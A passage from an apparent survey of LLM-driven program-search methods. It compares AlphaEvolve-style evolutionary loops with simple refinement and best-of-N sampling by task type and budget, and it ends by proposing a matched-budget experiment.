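The comparisons differ on which system is best, but their results are consistent within each type of task. When the answer is a few numbers and the score is exact, as in the uncertainty inequality, every method reaches the same value, and only reformulating the problem helps. When the score is noisy, as with scaffolds, careful retesting helps more than any search method.

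When first drafts crash or fail to compile, as on Kaggle and in Lean, the large gains come from error messages, and refinement is enough to achieve them. A shared store of earlier attempts starts to help when a solution needs many separate steps that later attempts can reuse, as in Problem 125 and the processor task. The least-squares tasks fall between these two cases, with a gain of about 15%.

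The pattern by task type is still partly a guess, because the evidence for each type comes from only a few tasks, and researchers did not choose those tasks to test the pattern. In the runs of Gupta and colleagues, the best set-up varied even among the three mathematical problems, and the complete OpenEvolve recipe ranked last among the fixed set-ups they compared.

### Whether small budgets hide the benefit of evolution

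A budget of $20 may be too small for an elaborate loop to show any advantage. An archive needs time to fill, and a weak idea needs many calls before it beats the current best. Some results support this. On the kissing problem, none of the three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested got beyond 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve reached 593. The ShinkaEvolve port in the 600,000-token study was still improving when its budget doubled. Results from independent sampling also level off, so a loop that builds on earlier work should eventually do better.

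Gideoni and colleagues reply that $20 is more than the $12 ShinkaEvolve's developers spent on their circle-packing run, and that the 500 to 800 programs it pays for are several times the 150 in that run. Users who adopt such a system for its efficiency will work at about this scale. Gideoni and colleagues also cite AlphaProof Nexus, where the simple agent kept up at hundreds of dollars per problem.

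That reply covers only part of the objection, because the simple agent in AlphaProof Nexus uses refinement, which also builds on its own earlier work. The objection is therefore sound against best-of-N but much weaker against refinement. The AlphaProof Nexus results also support the defenders on one point, since the full agent's savings came on two of the harder problems, where a search takes longest.

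Nobody has published a comparison of AlphaEvolve with independent refinement that uses the same models and the same thousands of dollars for both, on problems where neither reaches a known ceiling. Such a comparison would settle the matter, and a user can run a small version by giving refinement and the full loop the same budget, doubling it twice, and checking whether the loop's lead grows, with at least five runs of each.
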